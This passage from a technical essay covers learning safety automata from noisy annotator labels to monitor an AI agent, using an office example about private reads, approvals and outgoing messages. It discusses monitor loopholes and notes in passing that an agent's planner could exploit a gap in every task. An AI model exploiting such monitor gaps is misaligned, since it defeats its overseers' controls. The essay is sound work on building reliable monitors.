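The first product is the same for every automaton, so only the contradicted labels matter. Now suppose that, before seeing any labels, we consider a rule less probable the more states it has, with $\Pr[A]$ proportional to $\exp(-\lambda|A|)$ up to some maximum size. By Bayes' rule,

$$-\ln \Pr[A \mid \text{labels}] = \text{constant} + \sum_{i:\, A(w_i) \neq y_i} \ln\frac{1-e_i}{e_i} + \lambda|A| .$$

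The most probable automaton is therefore the one that minimises the total weight of the labels it contradicts plus a constant for each state, where each label has weight $\ln((1-e_i)/e_i)$. The noise-tolerant learners in the previous section minimise the same function, but this derivation justifies choosing particular penalties.

A label from Dana, with an error rate of 0.1, has weight $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Labels from Emil and Farah, with error rates of 0.3, have weight 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. So if Dana marks *rrs* unsafe and the other two mark it safe, the learner should treat it as unsafe unless labels on other traces outweigh the difference. A majority vote would have accepted *rrs* and could have led to the automaton in which a second private read cancels the first. But if both verdicts were equally probable beforehand, Dana's is right with probability only 62%, and another safe label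 from an annotator with Emil's error rate would outweigh hers.

An annotator who guesses has weight zero. One who is wrong more often than right has negative weight, so their labels count as evidence for the opposite verdict. An annotator who is never wrong has infinite weight, so the learner must agree with all their labels.

If the two kinds of error have different rates, the weight depends on the label. The penalty is $\ln((1-m)/f)$ for accepting a trace that the annotator marked unsafe, and $\ln((1-f)/m)$ for rejecting one that the annotator marked safe. For an annotator who overlooks 20% of violations ($m = 0.2$) and wrongly flags 2% of safe traces ($f = 0.02$), these weights are 3.69 and 1.59. An "unsafe" label then counts 2.3 times as much as a "safe" one. This is much smaller than the factor of 16 that came from giving both classes the same total weight.

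Keeping the labels separate also preserves the margin of a vote. If three annotators like Dana all mark a trace unsafe, an automaton that accepts it receives a penalty of 6.59. If one of the three marks it safe instead, the penalty for accepting it is only 2.20 higher than the penalty for rejecting it. After a majority vote, the learner would treat the two cases alike.

According to Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that a vote with these weights is optimal for a single question when the experts are independent and their accuracy is known. Several published learners could use such weights. Gaglione and colleagues' MaxSAT learner accepts a separate weight for each trace, though it learns temporal formulas. It also assumes that no trace has both labels, so we would have to label each trace with the winning verdict and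 use that verdict's margin as the weight.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same objective for finite-state machines. Its learner minimises the length of the machine's description plus penalties for examples the machine fails to explain. The penalties reflect uncertainty about the sensors, which may miss events or report ones that didn't happen. The method treats the outcome of each run, which corresponds to a human verdict, as certain. None of these learners takes its weights from annotators' error rates. Using the voting result to learn automata follows from the mathematics, but nobody seems to have published or tested it.

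A learner could also estimate the rule and the error rates together. It would learn an automaton, count how often each annotator contradicts it, recalculate the annotators' weights and learn again. In their review of crowdsourced labels, Ibrahim and colleagues observe that joint methods often do better than methods that settle the labels first, because they also use the content of the items. For traces, an annotator's labels on *rs* and *rrrrs* would affect how much weight their label on *rrs* gets. But if the first automaton happened to be Ben's rule, Ben would appear to make no errors, so the next round would give his labels more weight and learn the same rule again.

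### Learning from stated confidence

Annotators can also say how sure they are about each trace. Wu (2020), in *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles*, studies learners that receive such information. A confidence oracle is a function $Q$ that gives every string a score between $-1$ and $1$. The sign is the verdict and the size is the confidence. The distance between the oracle and an automaton is the total confidence of the verdicts on which they differ:

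$$d(Q, A) = \sum_x |Q(x)| \cdot [\operatorname{sgn} Q(x) \neq A(x)] ,$$

where $A(x)$ is 1 if the automaton accepts $x$ and $-1$ if it rejects $x$. The task is to find the smallest automaton whose distance from the oracle is at most $\eta$. It can ignore many hesitant verdicts or a few confident ones.

Wu suggests rescaling each probability to this range to get a score, so that 90% becomes 0.8 and 70% becomes 0.4. Two people who are 70% sure then balance one who is 90% sure, whereas the logarithmic weights favour the one who is 90% sure. Minimising the rescaled scores gives the fewest expected errors on the labelled traces, if we treat each trace separately, while the logarithmic weights give the most probable rule. The logarithmic weights also distinguish much more sharply between 90% and 99%, which have scores of 0.8 and 0.98 but weights of 2.20 and 4.60.

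Wu first tried a fast algorithm that builds the automaton state by state. It never creates too many states, but the bound on its error grows exponentially with the size of the target. This is because it evaluates each state using a single string that leads there, so a few misleading verdicts can send a transition to the wrong state. He then added the distance limit to a variant of Heule and Verwer's encoding and gave it to two general-purpose solvers. One was much faster, but the running time of both grew at least roughly exponentially with the number of states. Wu used only target automata that count a symbol and accept if the total is divisible by $n$, which he acknowledges may be unusually hard.

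Wu's examples of confidence oracles are neural networks and random simulations. People's statements about their own confidence need checking before they are used as weights, since the participants in Siu and colleagues' study were almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. If an annotator who claims to be 90% sure is right only 60% of the time, the correct weight is 0.41 instead of 2.20. The length of a recording may be a better guide to how reliable its label is. Wu proposes lowering a network's confidence on long strings, and the same adjustment would suit annotators who lose track of a pending approval. If they overlook 10% of violations in short recordings but 64% in long ones, and wrongly flag 2% of safe recordings, a "safe" label should have a weight of 2.28 on a short recording and 0.43 on a long one.

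Graded judgements may be worth collecting. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models on toxicity ratings from people in the United States and Germany. Training on five-point ratings reduced the models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a two-point version of the same ratings. The two-point version left out all neutral answers, so part of the difference may come from having less data.

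### Letting any annotator veto

A cautious owner might treat a trace as unsafe if any annotator flags it. This catches violations that most annotators miss, but it also keeps every annotator's false alarms. If five annotators each wrongly flag 5% of safe traces, independently, this rule mislabels $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, of safe traces.

Suppose each of these annotators also misses 20% of violations, and 50 of 1,000 recordings contain a violation. The table shows the expected number of wrong labels for different rules.

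| Objections needed out of five | Safe recordings marked unsafe | Violations marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 215 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 3 (majority) | 1 | 2.9 |

Compared with a majority vote, the veto avoids about three missed violations and adds 214 false alarms, which is worthwhile if one missed violation is as bad as about 74 false alarms. That may be true for an agent that could leak medical records. But requiring two objections avoids most of the same missed violations and adds only a tenth as many false alarms. Going from two objections to the veto's one is worthwhile only if a missed violation is as bad as about 600 false alarms.

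The comparison only counts wrong labels, and their effect on a learned automaton may be worse than the count suggests. Under the veto, about four-fifths of the "unsafe" labels in this example are wrong. A learner that treats these labels as correct will forbid much harmless behaviour, or return no automaton if a trace labelled "unsafe" has an extension labelled "safe".

The calculation also changes when annotators make the same errors. If all five flag the same harmless traces, the veto produces no more false alarms than one annotator would. It also catches no more violations than one annotator would if all five overlook the same ones.

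### When annotators have different rules

All the methods so far assume one right answer. When people disagree about the rule itself, it makes more sense to learn an automaton for each person or group and compare them. The owners could then see that Ben's automaton has a state for "approved for good" and Ana's does not, which is much easier to discuss than a list of disputed recordings.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) modelled each annotator's labels of conversations with a short list of learned rules over features of the text, such as "mentions a weapon". Each model labels a conversation unsafe if any rule applies and safe otherwise, so adding a rule can only make it stricter. These models are not automata and do not track the order of events. On labels from five language models, the learned models reproduced 71–83%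 of the verdicts in one dataset and 76–80% in another. When the researchers instructed a language model to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, the learned rules showed the difference.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and were judging the user's messages instead of the model's replies. Others marked a reply unsafe because the model changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said, and the instructions did not specify whether that was acceptable. Demographic groups also differed on questions such as whether it is enough to steer someone politely away from a false claim. The researchers recommend better training for misunderstandings, clearer wording for ambiguities and deliberation for differences in values, whereas a majority vote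 treats all three the same way.

#### Enforcing every rule at once

A monitor can enforce the intersection of several automata by running them side by side, so that the agent may do only what all of them allow. Giving each automaton a veto is less sensitive to slips than giving each label one, because an annotator's occasional wrong flag is weighed against all their other labels when their automaton is learned. Oesterling and colleagues propose a similar step, in which developers add the rules specific to underrepresented groups to the model learned from majority votes.

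The intersection is always at least as strict as the strictest annotator. Ben and Carla accept everything that Ana accepts, so the intersection of their three rules is Ana's rule. With more annotators who worry about different things, the intersection can be stricter than any of them wanted. Learning errors also accumulate. If five learned automata each wrongly reject an independent 5% of safe traces, their intersection rejects 23% of them. Each automaton also learns from fewer labels, since 1,000 labels divided among five people leave 200 for each. Learning one automaton per group of annotators reduces this problem if the members of each group share a rule.

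#### Leaving disputed traces undecided

Another option is to drop the disputed traces and learn from the rest. This can still favour one annotator, because the learned automaton gives a verdict on every trace, including the dropped ones. Ana and Ben agree that *ss*, *as* and *rras* are safe and *rrs* is unsafe. The only three-state safety automaton that fits these four labels is Ana's, which rejects *rars*, the trace they disagreed about. Ben's rule needs a fourth state, so a learner that favours smaller automata will choose Ana's over his.

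A monitor needs a third verdict to leave a trace undecided. It can run Ana's and Ben's automata together, let the agent continue while both accept, stop it if both reject, and ask the owners if they differ. In the office, the monitor would ask them when the agent tries to send a message after a second private read that nobody has approved. The owners would have to decide only the disputes that arise, although an agent that must act quickly can't always wait for them.

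#### One rule or several

The case for a single rule is that a monitor must eventually either allow an action or stop it. The owners are responsible for that decision, and annotators hired to apply a policy have no obvious right to change the policy. A single automaton is also easier to inspect and reuse. If an annotator has misread the instructions, preserving their view would keep the mistake.

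The case for preserving disagreement is that combining labels too early hides choices that people should make deliberately. Oesterling and colleagues found that for most demographic groups, the learned rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A learner trained only on majority labels would miss those objections. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces disagreement among its expert evaluators to different normative frameworks, which more labelling would not reconcile.

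Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, all applied to the same ratings, so their experiment is sometimes relevant here. The figures are changes in toxicity score relative to a model without fine-tuning.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
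| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked best, and requiring full agreement worked worst. Raters differed on about 85% of the items, so requiring full agreement left little data to learn from. The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the results, though, because averaging also leaves one rating per item and did almost as well as keeping them all. Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean the model learned what the raters meant, and a small automaton cannot absorb conflicting ratings as a language model can.

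For a safety automaton, it seems best to keep each annotator's labels separate until the owners know why the labels conflict. If annotators made careless mistakes, weighting the labels uses all the information in them. If they read the rule in two different ways, the owners should choose one reading, tell the annotators, and have them relabel the affected traces.

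## Does preferring the smallest automaton recover the intended rule?

Even a correctly labelled sample leaves most traces unlabelled, and the learners described so far mostly decide how to classify the rest by preferring automata with few states. This Occam bias is mathematically justified when the intended rule is small and the sample is large enough, because the smallest automaton that fits the sample will then very probably agree with the rule on nearly all traces drawn from the same distribution. It can still be wrong about rare traces, which may matter most for a safety rule.

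### Why a good fit is unlikely to be luck

There are at most 729 three-state safety automata over the office's three symbols. If one of them disagrees with the intended rule on at least 5% of the traces the agent produces, the chance that it still agrees with 200 correctly labelled traces, drawn independently, is at most $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. Even if all 728 wrong candidates were this bad, the chance that any of them would fit all 200 traces is below 3%. The prefix tree also fits these traces, but it would have fitted any labels that didn't contradict each other, so its fit is no evidence that it is right.

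The same argument works for any finite set of $N$ candidates that includes the intended rule. To ensure that every candidate that fits is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of traces, except with probability $\alpha$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{N}{\alpha}$$

correct labels, as Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain. With $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.05$, the office needs about 190. Because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, much larger sets of candidates remain affordable. Ten-state safety automata over three symbols number up to $10^{27}$, and about 1,300 labels are enough for them.

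The owners don't have to know the size of their rule in advance. If all labels are correct, the intended rule fits them, so the smallest automaton that fits has no more states than the intended rule. $N$ therefore counts only automata up to the intended rule's size.

Blumer and colleagues turned this argument into a general theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987), showing that a class of rules is efficiently learnable whenever a fast algorithm can always find a sufficiently small rule that fits the data. As Sakakibara states the condition in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples* (1990), the rule may be polynomially larger than the smallest one and may grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly than the sample does. This allowance matters for automata because finding the smallest automaton that fits the data is NP-hard.

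Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. For many classes, if any efficient learner exists, then so does one that finds nearly minimal rules. In their proof, the size of the resulting rule depended on the permitted chance of failure, a limitation that Keinath-Esmail removed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). The converse requires the class to be closed under exception lists, which means that changing the verdict on finitely many traces gives another rule in the class. Ordinary DFAs have this property because they can store exceptions in extra states, but safety automata lack it, so the converse doesn't apply directly to safety rules. For example, if we start with the rule that allows everything and make only *rs* unsafe, *rsa* is still safe, which no safety automaton can express.

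The proof depends on how few candidates there are, not on how simple they are. If we had chosen 729 machines with a hundred states each before seeing any labels, a bad one would be just as unlikely to fit them well. Herrmann argued in 2020 that these theorems therefore give no reason to believe simpler hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reject parts of his argument but accept this conclusion. They quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also disputes the common idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor.

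Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend small hypotheses on practical grounds. The theorem assumes that the intended rule is among the candidates, and a random set of 729 hundred-state machines would almost certainly not contain it. A learner that tries automata with one state, then two, then three will eventually reach the right size, even if nobody knows anything else about the rule. But the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learner predicts unseen cases better than guessing when averaged over all possible rules, so preferring small automata helps only if the rules people have in mind tend to be small. That seems plausible for offices and robots, but the experiments described so far used mostly random automata and did not measure whether it is true.

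### How many labels are enough when some are wrong?

Angluin and Laird allow for random flips by choosing the candidate that contradicts the fewest labels. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the intended rule contradicts that share on average, and a candidate that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of traces contradicts a share $\eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. With 10% wrong labels and a tolerance of 5%, these shares are 10% and 14%, and the sample has to be large enough to tell them apart. Angluin and Laird proved that

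$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\alpha}$$

labels are enough. For the 729 candidates, this is about 12,900, compared with 190 when all labels are correct.

A team might give up on seeing this number, but most of the increase comes from the proof and not from the wrong labels. Even with $\eta = 0$, the formula gives about 8,200. The proof estimates how often each automaton contradicts the labels and requires each estimate to be accurate to two percentage points. But both automata face the same labels, and where they give the same verdict, a wrong label counts equally against both. Only the traces on which they differ affect the comparison, and the bad candidate does at least as well as the intended rule only if at least half of the labels on those traces are wrong. A standard probability bound (Chernoff's) then shows that

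$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon\left(1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\right)}\,\ln\frac{N}{\alpha}$$

labels are enough. For the office, that is about 480.

| Wrong labels | Angluin and Laird's formula | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,200 | 190 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 240 |
| 10% | 12,900 | 480 |
| 20% | 22,800 | 960 |
| 30% | 51,400 | 2,300 |
| 40% | 205,600 | 9,500 |

These sample sizes are all sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had found a better bound, which grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends his result to infinite classes of rules whose VC dimension (a measure of how many examples a class can label in every possible way) is finite.

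The learner doesn't have to find the best candidate either. Sakakibara shows that, with enough labels, it can accept any sufficiently small hypothesis that contradicts at most a share $\eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)/2$ of them, where $\eta$ can be an upper bound on the error rate. In the office example, this threshold is 12%, halfway between the two expected shares.

All of these results assume random flips. Angluin and Laird give a small example of what can happen when some cases are harder to label than others. In a version adapted to the office, annotators mislabel 60% of a difficult kind of recording, which makes up 10% of the total, and only 2% of the rest. The intended rule then contradicts the 7.8% of labels that are wrong. A rule that gives the opposite verdict on the difficult recordings and is otherwise correct contradicts only 5.8% of the labels, so it fits them better than the intended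 rule does. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this outcome more certain.

### What a 5% tolerance allows

The guarantee limits the share of traces that the automaton gets wrong. If fewer than 5% of recordings contain a violation, an automaton that accepts everything is within a 5% tolerance. To rule it out, the owners have to set the tolerance well below the share of violations. With violations in 5% of recordings, a tolerance of 0.5% and a 10% labelling error rate, the direct comparison gives a sample size of about 4,800 labels for the office, while Angluin and Laird's formula gives almost 1.3 million.

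The guarantee also covers only traces that arise in the same way as the sample. Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers at one border post, but whose rule might not work elsewhere in the country. With a safety automaton, the agent that has to obey it can change which traces arise. Suppose the learned automaton has the earlier loophole, in which a second private read cancels the first, and therefore mislabels one recording in 200. It is 99.5% accurate on the recordings, but a planner may use the loophole in every task.

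### Enough data, but no practical way to search it

In the office example, a computer can test all 729 candidates against every label. For larger rules, there may be enough labels to determine the answer even though no known algorithm can find it in practical time. The standard example is learning parity with noise.

A parity rule labels a string of zeros and ones by whether the number of ones at a secret set of positions is odd or even. For strings of 1,000 bits, there are $2^{1000}$ possible secret sets. On random strings, a wrong set disagrees with the true rule half the time, so the data quickly rule it out. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 3,100 labelled strings are enough to identify the secret set with 95% confidence, by the same kind of calculation as above.

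If all labels are correct, each one gives a linear equation about the secret, and a computer can quickly solve the equations by elimination. But elimination combines many equations, so a few wrong labels spoil the result. The chance of picking 1,000 labels that are all correct is about 2 in $10^{46}$. Cleverer methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially, and no one has found an efficient one. A learner also can't build up the secret one position at a time, because a partly correct guess usually predicts the labels no better than chance.

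This difficulty carries over to automata. A DFA can compute such a parity with about two states per position, since it has to track only its position and whether the count so far is odd or even. We can make this a safety problem by adding a symbol at the end of each string that causes a violation exactly when the count is odd. An efficient learner for safety automata with randomly flipped labels would therefore also solve learning parity with noise.

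Other rules can be easier to learn. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest contradictions is NP-complete even for simple conjunctions, such as "$x_1$ and $x_4$ are both true", but they also gave an efficient learner for a class that includes these conjunctions. It tests each part of the rule separately, without searching for the rule with the fewest contradictions. People's safety rules probably resemble conjunctions more than parities. In the office rule, for example, each event has a visible effect of its own.

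### Several smallest automata, or one wrong one

More than one smallest automaton may fit the same labels. Ulyantsev and colleagues counted how often more than one minimal DFA fit correctly labelled strings from random automata. For each size and amount of data, they generated 100 problems over two symbols.

| States in the target | 5 strings per state | 10 strings per state | 25 strings per state |
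|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 31 | 14 |
| 8 | 91 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 99 | 43 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 | 52 | 8 |

For ten-state targets, 99 of 100 problems had more than one smallest automaton when there were 50 strings, compared with 43 when there were 100 strings and 12 when there were 250. These counts understate the ambiguity because they leave out automata that differ only in transitions that no string used. Those transitions matter for a monitor because they determine how it responds when an agent does something new.

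These ties don't contradict the Occam theorems. Given enough data, all the smallest automata will probably agree with the intended rule on most traces like those in the sample, and so with each other. They may still differ on unusual traces.

The smallest automaton can be wrong even when it is unique. Suppose the sample contains only *s*, labelled safe, and *rs*, labelled unsafe. If unused transitions are self-loops, exactly one two-state safety automaton fits, and it allows *s* and treats *r* as a violation. The learned rule is therefore never to read a private file, although no one labelled reading alone as unsafe. A rule about the order of the two events would need a third state.

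Marking one harmless recording, *r*, as safe corrects this, because two states are then no longer enough and the automaton must distinguish histories with a private read from those without. But the sample still provides no evidence about approval. If transitions that the sample never uses are made self-loops, a minimal automaton that fits enforces Schneider's rule of no sending after a private read. Approval has no effect until the sample includes a recording such as *ras*, marked safe. Recordings of permitted behaviour that comes close to a violation are therefore especially useful when the learner prefers small automata, because without them a blanket ban is often the smallest rule that fits.

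### Do smaller automata predict better?

In one of the Abbadingo experiments, running two versions of EDSM and keeping the smaller automaton solved more problems than either version alone. Hristodorescu (2025), in *DFA Learning*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, offers stronger evidence for small automata. He generated targets with 9 to 13 states and compared EDSM trained on all the training traces with exact SAT search on a subset, chosen either at random or by one of two methods that favour traces with different endings.

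| Method | Share of training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EDSM | 100% | 80.6% |
| Exact search | 50% | 93.8–97.0% |
| Exact search | 25% | 59.9–68.5% |

The smallest automaton for half the traces predicted much better than a small, but not necessarily the smallest, automaton for all of them. Exact search did much worse with a quarter of the traces, which for a ten-state target is about 40 instead of about 80. Ulyantsev and colleagues found that almost every sample of about 40 traces has several minimal automata for a target of that size. Hristodorescu didn't run EDSM on the reduced samples, so his results don't show which method is better when data are this scarce. The results also come from only five targets, each with five splits of the data, and all labels were correct.

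Another Delft thesis, *Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification* (Chirov, 2025), found no such benefit. It combined EDSM with SAT search as DFASAT does, but without DFASAT's other components. On 20 training sets from the StaMinA competition, the resulting automata had on average 2.2 fewer states than those from EDSM alone, a statistically significant reduction. But they were more accurate on held-out traces for some datasets and less accurate for others.

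The average change in accuracy is unclear. Chirov's results show an average gain of 1.0 percentage point when grouped by amount of data, but an average loss of 0.1 points when grouped by alphabet size, although both groupings cover the same 20 datasets. A wrong sign in one entry would explain the difference, and the change is small either way. Repeated runs on a single dataset varied far more, scoring 44%, 53%, 50% and 54%. Chirov attributes this variation to the solver, which can find different solutions for the same input.

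I don't think this is strong evidence against preferring small automata. The targets had about 50 states, so a reduction of two was minor, and the solver could not undo bad merges that EDSM had already made. It does show that shrinking an automaton after the important merges have been made isn't a reliable way to correct it.

Heule and Verwer explain why the smallest automaton can be the wrong goal. In models of software, many states permit completely different events. Labels rarely stop a learner from merging two such states, and the merged state permits the events of both. The automaton becomes smaller but accepts many more traces. If a monitor treats unexpected events as violations, each merge can make it miss some.

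Heule and Verwer's competition results suggest that the smallest automaton fitting the labels was often not the target. All the targets had about 50 states. Before the solver took over, the settled part of the learned automata had between 30 and 130 states, depending on the problem, and the solver usually added no more than six. On some problems, then, an automaton considerably smaller than the target fitted every label, so the target cannot have been the smallest. This happened more with large alphabets, where the learned automata tended to be smaller. They often found hundreds of different automata that looked good but were not accurate enough on their own. Letting these automata vote solved several of the problems, which suggests that they had made different mistakes.

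### What should an extra state cost?

When some labels may be wrong, the learner has to decide how many contradicted labels justify adding a state. The description-length principle offers a way to calculate this. Under this principle, the best automaton gives the shortest complete description of the labels, counting both the bits needed to specify the automaton and the bits needed to correct its mistakes.

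With 10% wrong labels, an efficient code uses 0.15 bits for a label that agrees with the automaton and 3.32 bits for one that contradicts it, so each contradiction adds 3.17 bits. This is the same weight, $\ln 9$, that an annotator with a 10% error rate received in the previous section, expressed in bits. Specifying one of the 729 three-state safety automata takes 9.5 bits, and specifying one of the $4^9 = 262{,}144$ four-state automata takes 18. The fourth state therefore adds 8.5 bits, and including it shortens the total description if it removes at least three contradictions.

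Adding a state takes more bits when the alphabet is larger, because every state needs a transition for every symbol. Going from three states to four adds about 2.83 bits for each symbol in the alphabet. The table shows how many contradictions the fourth state must remove to be worth adding.

| Symbols | Cost of the fourth state | Needed at 10% wrong labels | Needed at 1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
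| 3 | 8.5 bits | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 11.3 bits | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 28.3 bits | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 56.6 bits | 18 | 9 |
| 50 | 141.5 bits | 45 | 22 |

A fixed penalty per state, the same for every alphabet, ignores this. However, the table treats every transition as equally likely to lead to any state, which poorly describes rules in which most events change nothing. We could instead list only the transitions that lead to a different state and let all others loop back to the same one. With 20 symbols, adding a state to the office rule, with one event leading into it and another leading out, would then take about 18.5 bits, and six contradictions would justify it instead of 18. The method of Shvo and colleagues similarly penalises each transition between different states.

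So an automaton's description length depends on the language we describe it in, and we cannot use description length to decide which language is right. Herrmann considers this a weakness of the Occam theorems. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that how easy a rule is to learn depends on how we represent it, so a measure of simplicity should depend on the representation too.

The event abstraction also affects the number of states. If the log had a separate symbol for "message sent while a private read awaits approval", the office rule would need only two states, because that symbol would always be a violation. But if each of ten private files needed its own approval, with its own symbols, the automaton would need $2^{10}$ states to track which approvals were outstanding, in addition to the violated state. The engineer who chooses the symbols therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing,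 which rules count as simple.

### A rare exception and a cluster of wrong labels

Suppose the office adds a fourth symbol, *h*, for the start of a legal hold. During a hold, the agent must not send anything outside, even with approval. The rule now needs a fourth state, *hold*, in which *s* leads to violated and every other symbol leaves the state unchanged.

Holds are rare. Dozens of recordings in the sample begin with *h* and contain no message, and people correctly marked them safe. The agent sends a message in only four recordings that begin with *h*: *has*, *haas*, *hras* and *hrras*. People correctly marked all four unsafe. There are enough other labels to determine the original rule about reads and approvals.

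No three-state automaton handles the hold correctly. If *h* leads to clear or pending, the later approval leads to clear, and the automaton accepts the message. If *h* leads to violated, the automaton rejects the dozens of harmless recordings. The best three-state automaton therefore contradicts four labels, while the four-state automaton contradicts none. If the penalty for a fourth state exceeds the penalty for four errors, the learner keeps three states and discards the exception, and the resulting monitor lets the agent send approved messages during a legal hold.

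A different office has no rule about holds, but an annotator there misread the instructions and marked the same four recordings unsafe. The two offices' samples therefore contain the same traces with the same labels. A learner that sees only the sample must return the same automaton for both, so any penalty that removes the mistake in one office also removes the exception in the other.

Description length doesn't resolve this. With four symbols, the extra state adds 11.3 bits to the description. At an estimated error rate of 12%, the four contradictions add 11.5 bits, and the learner keeps the exception. At 13%, they add 11.0 bits, and it drops the exception. Owners rarely know their error rate this precisely. Angluin and Laird show that the smallest share of labels that any candidate contradicts can be used to estimate the error rate, since the intended rule contradicts only the wrong labels.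 But even with 1,000 labels and a known rule, this estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point.

More recordings help if annotators label the exception correctly more often than not. The evidence for the fourth state then grows with the sample, while the penalty for adding that state stays the same. But if only one recording in 1,000 shows a message after an approval during a hold, collecting four examples takes about 4,000 recordings. With 20 symbols and the simple code, the learner needs 18 examples, or about 18,000 recordings, even if all of them are labelled correctly.

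#### Repeated labels

Asking other people to label the four recordings again is much cheaper. If two more annotators label each one and make independent mistakes 10% of the time, we expect about seven of the eight new labels to be "unsafe" if the exception is real, and about one if it isn't. That difference is enough to decide whether to include the exception under any reasonable trade-off between automaton size and label errors. Relabelling doesn't help if the new annotators share the misreading. In that case the owners have to state the rule about holds, which they can do without looking at an automaton.

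#### Shared structure

Random label flips usually don't form a pattern that one extra state can explain, because the new state must treat every trace that reaches it the same way. If the sample contained 40 recordings of approved messages during a hold, and people had marked only four unsafe, adding a hold state would remove four contradictions and create 36. An exception is more credible when nearly all recordings of the same kind have the same label.

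At a 10% error rate, random flips have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reversing four particular labels. But 10,000 recordings can be divided into 2,500 separate groups of four, so even one such division would contain a fully reversed group about a quarter of the time. The penalty for adding a state accounts for this because it reflects how many different patterns the state could have fitted.

It also helps to check who gave the labels, because four "unsafe" labels from four people who worked separately are better evidence of a rule about holds than four from one person on one afternoon. The objective cannot reflect this difference if it treats all labels as independent. The learner would need to know who gave each label and allow for one person repeating the same mistake.

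#### Unequal costs

If relabelling is impossible, the owners can still consider how bad each mistake would be. At a 20% error rate, treating the four contradictions as labelling errors adds 8 bits and the extra state adds 11.3, so the evidence favours the three-state rule over the four-state rule by about ten to one. Enforcing the hold anyway is sensible if sending a message during a real hold would be more than ten times as bad as needlessly blocking one.

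This decision should come after calculating the odds. Giving every "unsafe" label more weight during learning would also protect the hold, but it would strengthen mistaken "unsafe" labels elsewhere in the sample. It is safer to learn both automata, find the traces on which they differ, and apply the costs only to those.

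## How can one check that a learned automaton matches intent before reusing it?

The usual test of a learned model, agreement with held-out labels, is weak evidence that a safety automaton matches intent. The same people labelled the training and held-out data, so both contain the same kinds of errors, and an automaton can score well on average while misjudging rare violations. A more informative check is to compare several automata that fit the labels about equally well and ask careful reviewers to judge traces on which the automata disagree. Reuse needs further checks, because a new task can produce traces unlike any that people have labelled.

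### What agreement with held-out labels measures

If random flips affect a share $e$ of the held-out labels, even a perfect automaton scores only $1-e$. By the same calculation as for the training labels, an automaton that is wrong on a share $d$ of traces scores $1 - e - d(1-2e)$. With $e = 10\%$ and $d = 5\%$, the two scores are 90% and 86%. Owners who know $e$ can calculate $d$ from the score, but the result depends heavily on $e$. If they only know that the flip rate is between 8% and 12%, an automaton that scores 86% could be wrong on anywhere from 2.6% to 7.1% of traces.

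Random flips leave the intended rule with the highest expected score, but persistent errors can give a wrong rule a higher one, as they can on the training labels. Suppose all the annotators share Ben's belief that the first approval covers everything after it, and that this belief changes the verdict on 4% of the held-out recordings. They also make random slips on 2% of all recordings. Ben's rule then scores 98% and the intended rule 94.2%, so a team that chooses between them by held-out accuracy will choose Ben's.

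Average accuracy also gives a missed violation and a false alarm the same weight. The table shows three automata tested on 1,000 correctly labelled recordings, 50 of which contain a violation.

| Automaton | Missed violations | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a loophole | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0 of 950 | 98% |
| Is too strict | 0 of 50 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 98% |
| Accepts everything | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 | 95% |

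Teams should therefore report the two error rates separately, along with the number of violations in the test, which is often small. An automaton that catches all 50 violations in a test could still miss up to 5.8% of violations like them, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that it misses less than 1%, the team must test it on 299 violations without a miss. If 5% of recordings contain a violation, that requires about 6,000 recordings.

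Wrong labels distort these separate rates too. In an earlier example, annotators marked 59 of 1,000 recordings unsafe, and 19 of those labels were wrong. A perfect automaton accepts these 19 recordings, so it would appear to miss 32% of the violations. The owners can correct for this by rejudging every held-out recording where the automaton and the label disagree. They should also check some where the two agree, because an automaton that has learned the annotators' misconception will agree with the wrong labels that misconception produced.

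### Can people check the automaton by reading it?

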